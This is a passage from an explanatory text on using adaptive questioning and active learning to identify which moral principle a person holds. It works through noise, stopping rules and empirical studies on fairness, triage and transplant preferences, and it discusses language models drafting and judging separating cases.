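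Principles that add up three or more weighted features also have an infinite star number, but how much this matters depends on the supply of cases. Suppose A always gains ten more life-years than B, and the pairs differ only in waiting time and dependants. Someone who cares mostly about life-years will pick A almost every time, so the questioner has to search for the few combinations that would make them pick B. A few pairs in which both patients gain equally would help a lot, because they would show how the person trades waiting time against dependants, and therefore which combination favours B most strongly. The questioner could put that combination into one of the original pairs and bisect from there. This is a kidney version of a geometric example by Dasgupta, in which even a tiny share of helpful cases is enough. But if they make up one pair in 10,000, the questioner has to look through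 about 10,000 pairs to find one.

Foot and Thomson avoided this search by writing the cases they needed. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, examines when picking from a pool of existing cases can work nearly as well. For weighted sums of features, it can if every mixture of differences between the patients turns up at least occasionally and no noticeable share of the pairs fits one exact proportion, such as two life-years gained for every year of age. If either condition fails, the pool can require about 1/ε answers where freely written cases require only about log(1/ε). Hospital records in which older patients always have fewer years to gain fail the first condition. Even when both conditions hold, with three or more features no pool size fixed in advance is large enough for every source of cases.

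A good rule can take far fewer answers to find than these worst-case results suggest. If someone has no special age band, the guess "longest wait, no exceptions" is right from the start, and the hundred or so questions serve to rule out the alternatives. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman (2008), in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, proved that as ε shrinks, active learning eventually needs fewer answers than random questions to find a good rule, often exponentially fewer. However, the questioner may not know when they have found one.

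Choosing cases actively can also reduce the number of answers needed when no candidate principle fits perfectly. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that a suitable algorithm always reduces the main term in that number by a factor proportional to the best candidate's error rate. If the best candidate is wrong on 10% of cases, the term shrinks to roughly a tenth of its size under passive learning, up to a constant factor. The simple halving rule does not guarantee this reduction.

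### Answers with mistakes

Now suppose two principles are equally likely, and the person answers wrongly with probability e, independently each time. The questioner asks only separating cases and wants to be 95% sure, which means odds of 19 to 1.

If the error rate is e, each answer is r = (1 − e)/e times as likely under the principle it favours as under the other, so it multiplies the odds by r. At an error rate of 15%, r is 0.85/0.15 = 5.67. One answer then gives odds of 5.67 to 1, or 85% confidence, and two matching answers give 32 to 1, or 97%. Opposite answers cancel out, so only the lead matters, meaning how many more answers favour one principle than the other. A lead of two is enough at 15%. At 30%, r is only 2.33. A lead of three gives 12.7 to 1, or 93%, so the questioner needs a lead of four, which gives 29.6 to 1, or 97%.

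The lead goes up or down by one with each answer, which makes it a random walk. The questioner stops when either principle leads by k. On average, each answer moves the lead towards the right principle by (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. At the end, the right principle leads by k with probability P and trails by k with probability 1 − P, so its average final lead is k(2P − 1). Dividing the total movement by the movement per answer gives the average number of answers:

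E(n) = k(2P − 1) / (1 − 2e), where P = rᵏ / (1 + rᵏ).

At a 15% error rate this is 2 × 0.9396 / 0.7 = 2.685, and at 30% it is 4 × 0.9347 / 0.4 = 9.347. The table adds two other error rates. Its last column assumes the two principles agree on 90% of ordinary cases.

| Error rate | Odds multiplied by | Bits from first answer | Lead needed | Average separating cases | Average random cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
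| 5% | 19 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 15% | 5.67 | 0.39 | 2 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 0.12 | 4 | 9.3 | 93 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.03 | 8 | 37 | 370 |

The bits are the expected information gain for an even split, as in the previous section. Later answers usually add less, because the questioner already favors one principle. At 15%, the second answer adds only 0.21 bits.

The random column is ten times the one before it because only one random case in ten separates the principles. How much choosing cases helps depends on how often the principles disagree. Choosing cases would only halve the number of questions if the principles agreed on half of ordinary cases, but would cut it by a factor of a hundred if they agreed on 99%.

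### Deciding when to stop

Stopping at a set confidence level saves questions compared with fixing the number in advance. With a fixed number and a majority vote, reaching 95% confidence takes five separating cases at an error rate of 15% and about fifteen at 30%. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) links this kind of questioning to sequential hypothesis testing, in which the number of observations depends on the results so far. In an ordinary significance test, checking after every answer and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. The rule used here already allows for repeated checking. At an error rate of 15%, the wrong principle reaches a lead of two first in 3% of sessions.

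Some sessions run much longer than the average. At 30%, one in five sessions takes more than twelve separating cases, and one in twenty takes more than twenty.

The confidence level is accurate only if the assumed error rate is accurate. A questioner who assumes 15% when the true rate is 30% will stop at a lead of two and report 97% confidence, but will be right only 84% of the time. Nowak's proof for noisy answers also depends on the assumed rate, which must be higher than the true one. The questioner therefore has to measure the true rate, for instance by giving people the same case twice, although this method misses some errors.

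Earlier knowledge changes the required lead. If surveys favour life-years over waiting time by 7 to 1, a single answer for life-years at a 15% error rate raises the odds to 40 to 1, and the questioner can stop. Reaching 95% confidence in waiting time would take a lead of three answers.

With more than two principles, a questioner could repeat each question until the majority answer seemed reliable, then eliminate principles as before. Nowak found it more efficient to keep every principle, lower the probability of those that disagree with an answer, and use the new probabilities to choose the next question. If the cases meet certain conditions, the number of questions this method needs grows in proportion to log(N/δ), where N is the number of principles and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong conclusion. Reaching 95% confidence in one of 1,024 equally likely principles means removing at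 least 9.2 of the 10 bits of uncertainty. That takes an average of at least 24 answers if 15% of answers are wrong, and at least 78 if 30% are.

People make more mistakes on some cases than on others, especially when they are nearly undecided. Hanneke and Yang's method repeats questions but limits how many it asks about cases with very unreliable answers. They proved that in a common model of such errors, where answers to some cases can be arbitrarily close to random, the best active method always needs fewer answers in the worst case than asking random questions does.

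### Slips, biases and tiredness

All these calculations treat mistakes as random slips, like clicking the wrong button. Repeating a case and taking the majority answer removes slips fairly well. With three answers, the majority is wrong 6% of the time if the error rate is 15%, and 22% of the time if it is 30%.

A steady bias produces the same wrong answer every time. Suppose the descriptions of 15% of cases lead a person to answer against their own principle, and the person makes no other errors. A questioner who repeats one case three times will get three identical answers. Treating these as independent gives odds of 182 to 1, or 99.5% confidence, although the chance that the answers reflect the person's principle is still 85%. Remembering the first answer can have the same effect, because the person may repeat it to be consistent. Three different separating cases are better evidence, as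 long as the errors in each are unrelated to those in the others.

New cases don't help either when a bias affects every case in the same direction. For example, a person who follows life-years might tend to choose whichever patient comes first on the page. If the questioner always lists the younger patient first, the person might choose that patient in 60% of the cases that set life-years against youth. A questioner who stops once one principle leads by two answers would then wrongly conclude "youngest first" 69% of the time. Requiring a lead of four would raise that error rate to 84%. Randomising the order fixes this problem, because the habit then favours each principle equally often. It would not fix a bias towards younger patients that had another cause, such as their descriptions always being more vivid.

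Fatigue limits how many questions one person can usefully answer. If a tired person's error rate rises from 15% to 30%, it takes more than three of their answers to give as much information as one did before. They may also start using a shortcut, such as always picking the younger patient, and their answers will then look exactly as if they were following a principle.

With a limit of twenty questions and a 30% error rate, about 95% of sessions that use only separating cases will reach the required lead of four. Twenty random cases have a 13% chance of containing at least four separating ones. If the questions run out before the lead reaches four, the questioner can still report the current probability of each principle.

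## What happened when adaptive questions were put to real people?

The number of questions that adaptive questioning saves depends on how people really answer. A few research teams have tried the method on live participants or on answers from earlier surveys. Only Srivastava and colleagues tried to find out which of a short list of principles each person follows. The other teams estimated how much weight people give to different features, or just predicted their answers. Only one team tested adaptive questions against random ones on live participants, which is the most direct way to see whether choosing the questions helps.

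### Four definitions of fairness

Some American courts use algorithms to predict who will reoffend, and hospitals use similar ones to predict disease. Researchers have defined fairness between groups in several ways, and an algorithm generally can't satisfy all of them at once. Srivastava and colleagues therefore asked which definition best matches ordinary people's judgements.

Each question showed ten imaginary people, colour-coded by race and gender, along with what each person went on to do and what two algorithms had predicted. The participant chose which algorithm they thought was more discriminatory and explained why. The two algorithms always had the same overall accuracy.

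A simplified example has two groups of five people, X and Y. Three people in X and one in Y go on to reoffend. Algorithm 1 flags all four as future offenders, along with one other person in each group. Algorithm 2 also flags all four, along with two other people in Y, so each algorithm makes two mistakes.

| Principle | What should be equal across groups | Algorithm 1 (X, Y) | Algorithm 2 (X, Y) | More discriminatory |
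|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people flagged | 80%, 40% | 60%, 60% | Algorithm 1 |
| Error parity | Share of wrong predictions | 20%, 20% | 0%, 40% | Algorithm 2 |
| False discovery parity | Share of flagged people who don't reoffend | 25%, 50% | 0%, 67% | Algorithm 2 |
| False negative parity | Share of reoffenders not flagged | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | Neither |

These four principles were the candidates. The program drew the first question at random and used the approximate version of EC² to choose the rest from 9,262 possible questions. Each person answered at most 20. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One hundred answered questions about predicting crime, and another hundred answered questions about predicting skin cancer.

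The researchers registered in advance that they expected most participants to favour equal false negative or false positive rates for crime, and equal accuracy for cancer. Both expectations were wrong. A participant matched a principle if the program gave that principle a likelihood above 80%. Demographic parity matched 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, while another 14% and 24% matched no principle.

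Guessing doesn't explain this result, because simulated participants who answered at random seldom ended up with demographic parity. The share varied little with gender, age or education. In the crime scenario, it was 80% among liberals and 74% among conservatives, although only about a fifth of participants were conservatives.

### How reliable did the program expect people to be?

To interpret an answer, the program needs to know how likely a follower of each principle is to give it. Srivastava and colleagues first measured how unequally an algorithm treats the groups, using a number called the generalized entropy index:

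E = (1/2N) · Σ [ (b/μ)² − 1 ], summed over the N groups.

Here b is a group's rate on the measure that the principle cares about, such as the share flagged, and μ is the average of these rates. The probability that a follower of the principle calls algorithm 1 more discriminatory is then

P = exp(E₁) / ( exp(E₁) + exp(E₂) ).

In the example, someone who follows demographic parity sees that algorithm 1 flags X at twice the rate of Y, while algorithm 2 flags both groups equally. The indices are 0.056 and 0, so the formula gives a P of only 51.4%, which is close to guessing. Even in the most extreme test with four groups, where one algorithm flags people in only one group and the other flags all groups equally, P is only 82%, with indices of 1.5 and 0.

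For the study's best-known comparison, the researchers simulated a follower of each principle, who answered according to this formula. One principle reached a high likelihood after about 20 answers with adaptive tests, but took at least 600 with random tests. Part of that thirtyfold saving probably comes from the formula. The simulated people were fairly reliable when the algorithms differed greatly, and the program could pick such tests, whereas random tests often left them close to guessing. A real person who always noticed a difference like 80% against 40% would reveal much more in each random test, so far fewer than 600 would be enough. Srivastava and colleagues describe their formula as one reasonable choice among many. No real participant answered a random series, so the study doesn't show how many questions the method saved with people.

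### What happened without demographic parity

The researchers also ran the experiment with two other principles in place of demographic parity. False positive parity requires the algorithm to flag the same share of non-reoffenders in each group. False omission parity requires that the same share of unflagged people in each group reoffend. Fifty people took part in each scenario.

| Principle | Crime | Cancer | Crime, without demographic parity | Cancer, without demographic parity |
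|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% | not listed | not listed |
| Error parity | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| False discovery parity | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| False negative parity | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| False positive parity | not listed | not listed | 32% | 18% |
| False omission parity | not listed | not listed | 0% | 0% |
| No match | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

Srivastava and colleagues read the rise in unmatched participants as support for their main result, and it does provide some. But about half of the participants still matched a principle with a likelihood above 80%. If most people really follow demographic parity, many of these matches must be wrong, so a participant can match a wrong principle with high likelihood when the right one is missing from the list.

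Another possible explanation would count against the main result. A third of people in the crime scenario may care about false positives, and the main experiment may have matched them with demographic parity only because it was the closest principle available. Demographic parity and false positive parity are easy to confuse, since an algorithm that flags more people in a group will often flag more innocent ones too. The example above would separate them. Algorithm 1 wrongly flags one of the two non-reoffenders in X and one of the four in Y, while algorithm 2 wrongly flags none in X and two of the four in Y. False positive parity therefore counts against algorithm 2, and demographic parity against algorithm 1. But no version of the experiment listed both principles, even though the researchers' prediction for the crime scenario mentioned false positive rates.

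### Did people choose the principle that was easiest to see?

Demographic parity is the only one of the four original principles that ignores what the people went on to do, so a participant can apply it by counting the flagged people of each colour. One participant whom the program matched with this principle explained a choice by writing, "It expected only black females to reoffend." Someone in a hurry might answer this way without believing that demographic parity is the right test of fairness.

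The researchers tried to remove this advantage with a second interface, which calculated the rates for all four principles and displayed them in a drop-down menu. Only 20 people used it in each scenario. Demographic parity matched 17 of them for crime but only 9 for cancer, which is no longer a majority. By chance alone, a fall from 73% to 45% would happen only about one time in fifty with samples of this size. The result for crime therefore looks fairly robust to the interface, while the result for cancer seems to depend on how the program presents the information. (The version without demographic parity also used the drop-down menu, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those of the main experiment.)

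The displays left out a lot that might matter. One participant wanted to know the people's age and education. The two algorithms were also always equally accurate, so when a participant's choices matched demographic parity, we can't tell how much accuracy they would give up for it. In a separate survey, participants chose among three algorithms. The most accurate was right 94% of the time but was ten percentage points less accurate for women than for men, and the least accurate was right 86% of the time for both. Participants gave more weight to accuracy when the algorithm was predicting cancer than when it was predicting how severe someone's flu would be.

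The main check on the matched principles was the participants' written explanations. The study didn't hold back any questions to test whether a matched principle could predict new answers. The explanations sometimes fitted the program's results well. For example, one person whom the program couldn't match to a principle gave reasons that shifted between missed reoffenders and accuracy within groups.

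### Ten adaptive questions against ten random ones

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, made the comparison missing from the fairness study. They studied which COVID-19 patients should get a critical care bed when there are too few. They generated 25 policies that rank patients by age and days waited, and simulated each one's results with British data from 2020. Participants compared two policies at a time by the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and six age groups' chances of surviving and of getting a bed.

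The method assumes that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of such features. It tracks all the weights that fit the person's answers, allowing for some inconsistency, and rates each policy by the lowest score that any of these weights would give it. It recommends the policy with the highest rating. It then picks the question that would raise this highest rating the most if the person gave the least helpful answer. The method therefore places no value on a question that would narrow down the weights but couldn't improve the recommendation.

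Every participant answered ten adaptive questions, chosen by the method, and ten random ones. Half did the adaptive questions first and half the random ones, with three short puzzles in between to take their minds off the first set. The researchers then applied the same recommendation rule to each set of answers and asked the participant to choose between the two recommended policies.

The researchers recruited 250 people and analysed 193, after removing those who had answered too fast or carelessly. In the final question, 38 of the 193 had no preference, in some cases because both sets of answers had led to the same policy. Of the other 155, 94 (61%) preferred the policy from the adaptive questions and 61 (39%) preferred the one from the random questions. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The 21% advantage that Johnston and colleagues report is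 the gap between these two shares before rounding.

This is better evidence than a simulation because the participants themselves decided which recommendation was better. Mistakes in their final answers would tend to make the adaptive recommendation's advantage look smaller than it was. If 15% of those answers were mistakes, about 65% of participants actually preferred the adaptive recommendation.

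The adaptive recommendation appeared on the left of the screen for 117 people and on the right for 76, a surprisingly uneven split for a random process. A habit of choosing the left-hand policy would therefore have helped it a little. But people's choices didn't differ significantly between the two placements, and the habit would have to be almost universal to explain the whole result.

Johnston and colleagues also report that the adaptive questions gave an average guaranteed score of 0.60, compared with 0.52 for random questions. This is less impressive, since the method picks questions to maximise that score. Participants also took only six and a half minutes on average to complete the questionnaire, less than 20 seconds per question, though each question contained 28 figures.

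The trial compared recommendations and did not identify anyone's principle. It also didn't test how many random questions would have matched ten adaptive ones, or whether either recommendation was the person's favourite among the 25 policies. Keswani and colleagues cite this trial and the fairness study as evidence that active learning can elicit preferences efficiently, but only the COVID-19 trial compared adaptive questions with random ones using real people.

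### Estimating weights

Two studies of how people weigh competing claims are smaller steps towards identifying a principle. In *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, Chen, Williams and colleagues (2022) asked 33 Mechanical Turk workers how to distribute a virus cure among six groups, including the elderly, caregivers, essential workers and people with military service. Each worker answered 20 questions, chosen by expected information gain. For each group, the program estimated a weight and a threshold, meaning the share of the group that could be cured before further cures stopped counting, so it could represent a view such as "elderly people first, until most of them are cured". The estimates agreed well with the reasons people wrote down, but the study had no random baseline.

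In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of heart transplant policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery. Their method needed about 40 adaptive questions to estimate how much weight each person gave each result. That is a lot of questions, and the researchers excluded people who gave up, which they did after about eight questions on average. Participants who finished also answered ten random questions, but the researchers used these only to test the estimated weights. They didn't estimate anyone's weights from random questions alone, so this study doesn't provide a random baseline either.

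To test whether a weighted sum is too simple to capture moral preferences, the researchers compared it with several methods that gave a language model each person's answers and written explanations. None of these predicted the person's choices more accurately. Zilberstein and colleagues then searched for a transplant policy that would score well under the participants' combined weights. The policy they found achieved 95% of the best score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American policy.

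Asking about the results of a whole policy has an advantage over asking about two patients, because some priorities can't be detected from answers about individual cases, as Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. For example, someone who wants an algorithm to treat groups proportionally can't express this by choosing between two patients, because the right choice depends on what happens to everyone else. Demographic parity is one such priority, and the fairness study could detect it only because each question showed predictions for ten people at once.

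### Choosing whom to ask

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, used active learning to choose people instead of cases. In a survey about energy policy in a Dutch municipality, 1,376 residents each divided 100 points among six options, and many also explained their choices, giving 3,229 explanations. The researchers wanted to use both the points and the explanations to estimate how each resident ranked five values.

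Residents' choices and explanations often conflict. A resident might support an option that usually goes with sustainability but mention only its cost. Either the language model has misread the explanation, or the resident's reasons differ from what the choice suggests. The strategy was to start with the residents whose choices and explanations produced the most different rankings, and ask them whether the model had understood their explanations correctly. The corrected explanations would then help train the model to read everyone else's.

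The researchers tested this strategy using labels that human annotators had already given to the explanations, so they didn't contact anyone. They compared it with picking residents at random and with picking the explanations the model was least certain about. All three came close to the best achievable performance with about 30% of the explanations, and they did not differ significantly.

One likely reason is that the strategy tended to pick people who had written very little. If someone gives one short explanation, most of the five values tie in the ranking based on it, and this ranking is usually far from the one based on the points. The strategy counted this gap as conflict, though it mostly came from a lack of information. Liscio and colleagues also found that the two rankings were often far apart even with correct labels, so a large gap wasn't a good sign that the model had made a mistake.

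The explanations themselves were useful, however. Two human evaluators judged which of two values mattered more to a resident. Where they agreed, the best combination of points and explanations matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as the points alone. But they agreed on only 45% of the comparisons both had judged, so it's hard to say what the right ranking would have been.

### Stopping after eight questions

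*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides which survey questions to ask and when to stop. It summarises a person's values as 32 numbers with no fixed meaning, then uses them to adjust a language model to answer as the person would. The main test used the World Values Survey, a large international survey on subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. The data covered 5,652 people in Britain and the United States, and the researchers kept 848 of them for testing.

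The system scores a question by its expected predictive information gain, which is the amount the answer should reveal about the person's answers to *other* questions. For a question x and a set of target questions t, the score is

EPIG(x) = average over t of [ H(yₜ) − expected H(yₜ) after the answer to x ],

where yₜ is the person's answer to target question t and H is its entropy. This differs from the information gain used to tell principles apart. Suppose two principles agree on every target question. An answer that shows which one a person follows would then have a score of zero, since it wouldn't change any of the predictions. The method is therefore suited to predicting answers, but can miss exactly the rare disagreements that someone comparing principles wants to find.

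The system stops when the best remaining question's score falls below a set fraction of the score of the person's first question. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions. By then it had achieved 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that the person's full set of answers would have given. Two questions were enough for 70%. A standard adaptive test, of the type used in exams, reached at most 42%, but it was a weak comparison for such a varied survey because it places everyone on a single scale.

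Xu and colleagues also tested the system on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans about medicine, science, risk and their general worldview. The system stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions and achieved 62.5% of the possible improvement. The standard test achieved 58.3%, which was not significantly different.

These percentages are shares of a small improvement. Even with all of a person's answers, the adjusted language model predicted 64.9% of their other World Values Survey answers correctly, compared with 63.3% when it used an average person's profile. On questions that divided people more evenly, the figures were 55.5% and 51.9%. The improvement seems to be small partly due to the language model. When the researchers predicted answers directly from the 32 numbers, without the language model, accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 72.7% for an average profile.

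In these tests, the system looked up answers from surveys people had already completed, so nobody answered the questions in the order it chose. Xu and colleagues also don't list random questions among their comparison methods, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from choosing the eight questions well rather than from asking any eight.

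## Can language models find or write the separating cases?

In the fairness and transplant studies, every case came down to numbers, so a program could calculate how each principle would judge it. Most moral principles exist only in words, and so do most of the situations they cover. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write such situations and apply principles to them. They could therefore take over much of what Foot and Thomson did by hand. The full procedure would have six steps:

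1. State the rival principles in words.
2. Have a model draft many cases.
3. Have a model predict each principle's verdict on each case.
4. Score how strongly the verdicts disagree.
5. Discard cases that are unclear or unrealistic.
6. Put the best remaining case to a person, update the probabilities of the principles, and repeat.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately. Predicting the verdicts is the hardest step to trust, because a written principle often doesn't settle what is right in a new case.

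### Two principles about promises

Under the harm principle, not doing what you promised is wrong if it leaves anyone worse off, and fine otherwise. Under the release principle, it is wrong unless the person you promised has released you. Suppose a model drafts five cases about Ana and predicts how likely a follower of each principle is to call her conduct wrong. The percentages are invented. The last column gives the expected information gain, assuming the two principles are equally likely.

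| Draft case | Harm | Release | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving day: Ana promised to help Ben move house. She goes to the beach, and he hurts his back. | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Grave: Ana promised a dying friend to visit her grave every year. After ten years she stops. Nobody else knew of the promise. | 40% | 90% | 0.21 |
| Copies: Ana promised to water Ben's tomatoes. She lets them die and replaces them with atom-for-atom copies. | 5% | 95% | 0.71 |
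| Rain: Ana promised to water Ben's tomatoes. The forecast is rain all week, so she stays at home, and they thrive. | 10% | 90% | 0.53 |
| Car: Ana promised to lend Ben her car. She asks to be let off, he politely agrees, and he loses a day's pay. | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |

The moving-day case doesn't help tell the principles apart because Ana acted wrongly under both. The grave case has low information gain because the harm principle doesn't settle whether a dead person can be worse off, though it would score as high as the rain case on a simple vote count.

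The copies case has the highest score, but nobody can copy a tomato plant atom by atom, and the machine might distract a person from the question. The rain case tests the same difference with ordinary weather. A good filter would discard the copies case or have the model rewrite it to be more like the rain case.

If a person calls Ana's conduct wrong in the rain case, the release principle becomes nine times as likely as the harm principle. The car case is worth asking next because the same answer there favours the harm principle. If the person answers "wrong" both times, the odds return to even. One answer may have been a slip, or the person may hold a principle that wasn't on the list, that people should always do what they promised.

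### The same words can lead to different verdicts

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange in which GPT-4 played a robot that operates a lift and obeys Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The laws forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. During a deadly outbreak, a couple who didn't know about the lockdown asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut them in the lift to keep them safe. Later it let them out, because keeping them there might do more harm than good. One can defend either decision from the wording of the same laws.

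In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how often the result changes when the same principles are applied in a different way. Their data were choices between two chatbot responses, not moral cases. Language models first proposed principles that might explain the choices. The researchers then applied these principles in two ways. In one, a model read the whole list and picked a response. In the other, the model applied each principle separately, and the response with the most votes won. The two methods picked the same response 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

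The researchers also had six models apply individual principles. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they favoured the same response about 73% of the time. When the same model did the task twice, its answers matched 81% of the time.

If one model applies the harm principle and another applies the release principle, some of their disagreement will therefore come from the models rather than the principles. Two models as inconsistent as those in this study would disagree on about 27% of cases even if both were given the same principle, and a single model given that principle twice would disagree with itself on 19%. Disagreement between rival principles is evidence of a real difference only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline, which a questioner can measure by running the procedure with two copies of one principle.

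Searching through many drafts makes the problem worse, because a program that looks for cases where the two principles' predicted verdicts differ will also flag cases where the model made a mistake. If a model departed at random from its usual verdict about 11% of the time, it would give the same verdict twice 81% of the time. Suppose it drafts 1,000 cases, and the two principles differ on only ten. With one prediction per principle, the program would flag about 200 drafts, and the principles would differ on only eight of them. Taking the majority of five predictions per principle would cut the flagged drafts to about 31, including nearly all of the ten, and taking the majority of nine would cut them to about 13. But repetition doesn't help when a model misreads a principle the same way every time.

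Models can also hide real disagreements between principles. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, the model that read the whole list predicted 64.5% of people's choices correctly, compared with 60.7% for the vote. The researchers suggest that the model filled gaps in the principles with its own preferences. If a model filled the gaps in two moral principles with the same background views, the principles would look more alike than they are.

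### Making the principles clearer

One remedy is to revise the principles before looking for cases. Clifford and colleagues dropped principles that seldom applied or often predicted the wrong choice, and had a model rewrite the borderline ones using examples of each principle's successes and failures. Agreement between the two methods of applying a list rose from 73% to 78%, but agreement between different models hardly changed.

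He and colleagues borrowed another remedy from law, where courts follow conventions for reading statutes. They took 56 rules from the document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, and had five other models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. Random errors could explain much of this disagreement, because five judges who each made random errors 11% of the time would be unanimous in only 56% of cases. But for a few rules, such as one about wanting only what benefits humanity, the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations, which is more than random errors at that rate can explain.

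The researchers then tested twelve instructions on the five most disputed rules. Each instruction told every model to read the rule in the same way, such as by sticking closely to its literal words or by following its general purpose. Models with no instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules. But the best instruction varied by rule, and only a few of the twelve helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

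Rewriting can also change a principle into a different one. Changing "leaves anyone worse off" to "leaves any living person worse off" settles the grave case, but it also removes the view that broken promises can harm the dead from the candidates. It would be safer to keep both readings as versions of the harm principle and group them together, as the edge-cutting method EC² does.

### Does the principle settle the case?

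Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to measure this. They ask several raters whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A rater's judgement is

x = (q + 1 − q′) / 2,

where q is 1 if the rater answers that the policy permits the case and 0 if not, and q′ is 1 if the rater answers that the policy prohibits it and 0 if not. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the disagreement about the case is

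d = 4 · x̄ · (1 − x̄).

The value d is 0 when all raters give the same clear verdict and 1 when they split evenly. Averaging d over many cases gives the ambiguity of the policy.

Asking both questions shows when a policy doesn't cover a case. Suppose a policy bars students from using AI for homework, and a student uses it to quiz herself on the course. A rater may think the policy neither permits nor prohibits this, which makes x one half. If every rater thinks so, d is 1, even though they all agree.

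When choosing cases, each case's score is more useful than the average. If the percentages in the promise table came from a panel of raters, the harm principle would score 0.96 on the grave case, and both principles would score 0.36 on the rain case. A questioner who accepted only cases where both principles score below 0.5 would drop the grave case and keep the rain case.

Readers can disagree about what a policy permits even when it sounds precise. To show this, Dong and colleagues designed sets that each contain two policies, four cases and two groups of raters, and that follow the pattern below. "Yes" means the group thinks the policy permits the case.

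| Case | Vague-sounding policy, group 1 | Vague-sounding policy, group 2 | Precise-sounding policy, group 1 | Precise-sounding policy, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Q | No | No | Yes | No |
| R | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| S | No | No | No | Yes |

In every case, the groups agree about the vague-sounding policy and disagree about the precise-sounding one. The researchers expanded one such set to 20 policies and had language models play 30 raters with different outlooks. Their measure correctly ranked the ten policies the groups agree about as the least ambiguous. A model asked directly to rate each policy's ambiguity put them in nearly the opposite order. The researchers had built the set to expose this weakness, so we can't infer from the result how often direct ratings go wrong in practice.

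The table also shows how much ambiguity can interfere with separating principles. The two policies give different answers in cases Q and R for group 1 and in cases P and S for group 2, so no case separates them for both groups. If the questioner doesn't know which way a person reads the precise-sounding policy, each case provides only 0.31 bits about which policy the person follows. If the questioner knew the reading, the right case would provide a full bit.

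Simulated raters only roughly match real ones. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on free speech and had 30 people judge each policy against 20 real campus controversies. Ambiguity scores from simulated raters had a rank correlation of 0.48 with those from people, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Asking a model to rate ambiguity directly did much worse, which suggests that models should judge specific cases rather than the wording alone.

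### Writing cases on which principles disagree

Dong and colleagues produced cases for the simulated raters by giving a model two policies at a time and asking for situations that comply with one but violate the other. This is the drafting step in the procedure. But the people in their study judged only the real controversies, so we don't know whether they would have found the model's cases clear or agreed with its predictions.

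In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used models to write cases on a much larger scale. They were looking for gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, and models then wrote requests that forced a chatbot to trade one value against the other. One request, which set responsible creativity against moral instruction, asked for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The models also wrote versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests.

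Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of two values. Disagreement on a request was the standard deviation of the scores for one value or the other, whichever was larger. When two requests were similar, the selection method preferred the one that caused more disagreement. The researchers compare this to query by committee, with the models as the committee.

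Disagreement between models did help find problems. All five OpenAI models failed a check against OpenAI's own specification on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests where these models disagreed strongly. When every model fails despite answering in different ways, the specification may contain incompatible requirements. The three models that did the checking agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, much like the models in the study by Clifford and colleagues.

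The members of this committee were separately trained models, so they might have disagreed over a request because they differed in style, knowledge or caution. To compare principles, the same model should apply each one in turn, so that only the principle changes. The methods for drafting requests are easier to reuse for moral cases. Zhang and colleagues found that different models tended to write about different topics, so they used three for variety. They also found that models wrote harder and more relevant requests when they reasoned first.

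Vision researchers have gone further and built inputs specifically to make two hypotheses disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, compared nine programs that recognise handwritten digits, to see which came closest to human vision. All of them read ordinary digits well, so ordinary digits could not tell them apart. The researchers therefore started with an image of random noise and changed it step by step until one program saw a 7 and another saw a 3. They measured progress with the score

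c = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) },

where p_A(7) is program A's probability that the image contains a 7. Taking the minimum means that the score is high only if both programs are confident and they contradict each other. Whatever a person sees in such an image, at least one of the programs must be wrong.

The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75. For two principles that give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent score is the lower of the two verdicts' confidence levels. The rain case would pass with a score of 0.9, and the grave case would fail with 0.6. A program can have a model rewrite a story repeatedly and keep each change that raises the score, since it can't alter a story pixel by pixel.

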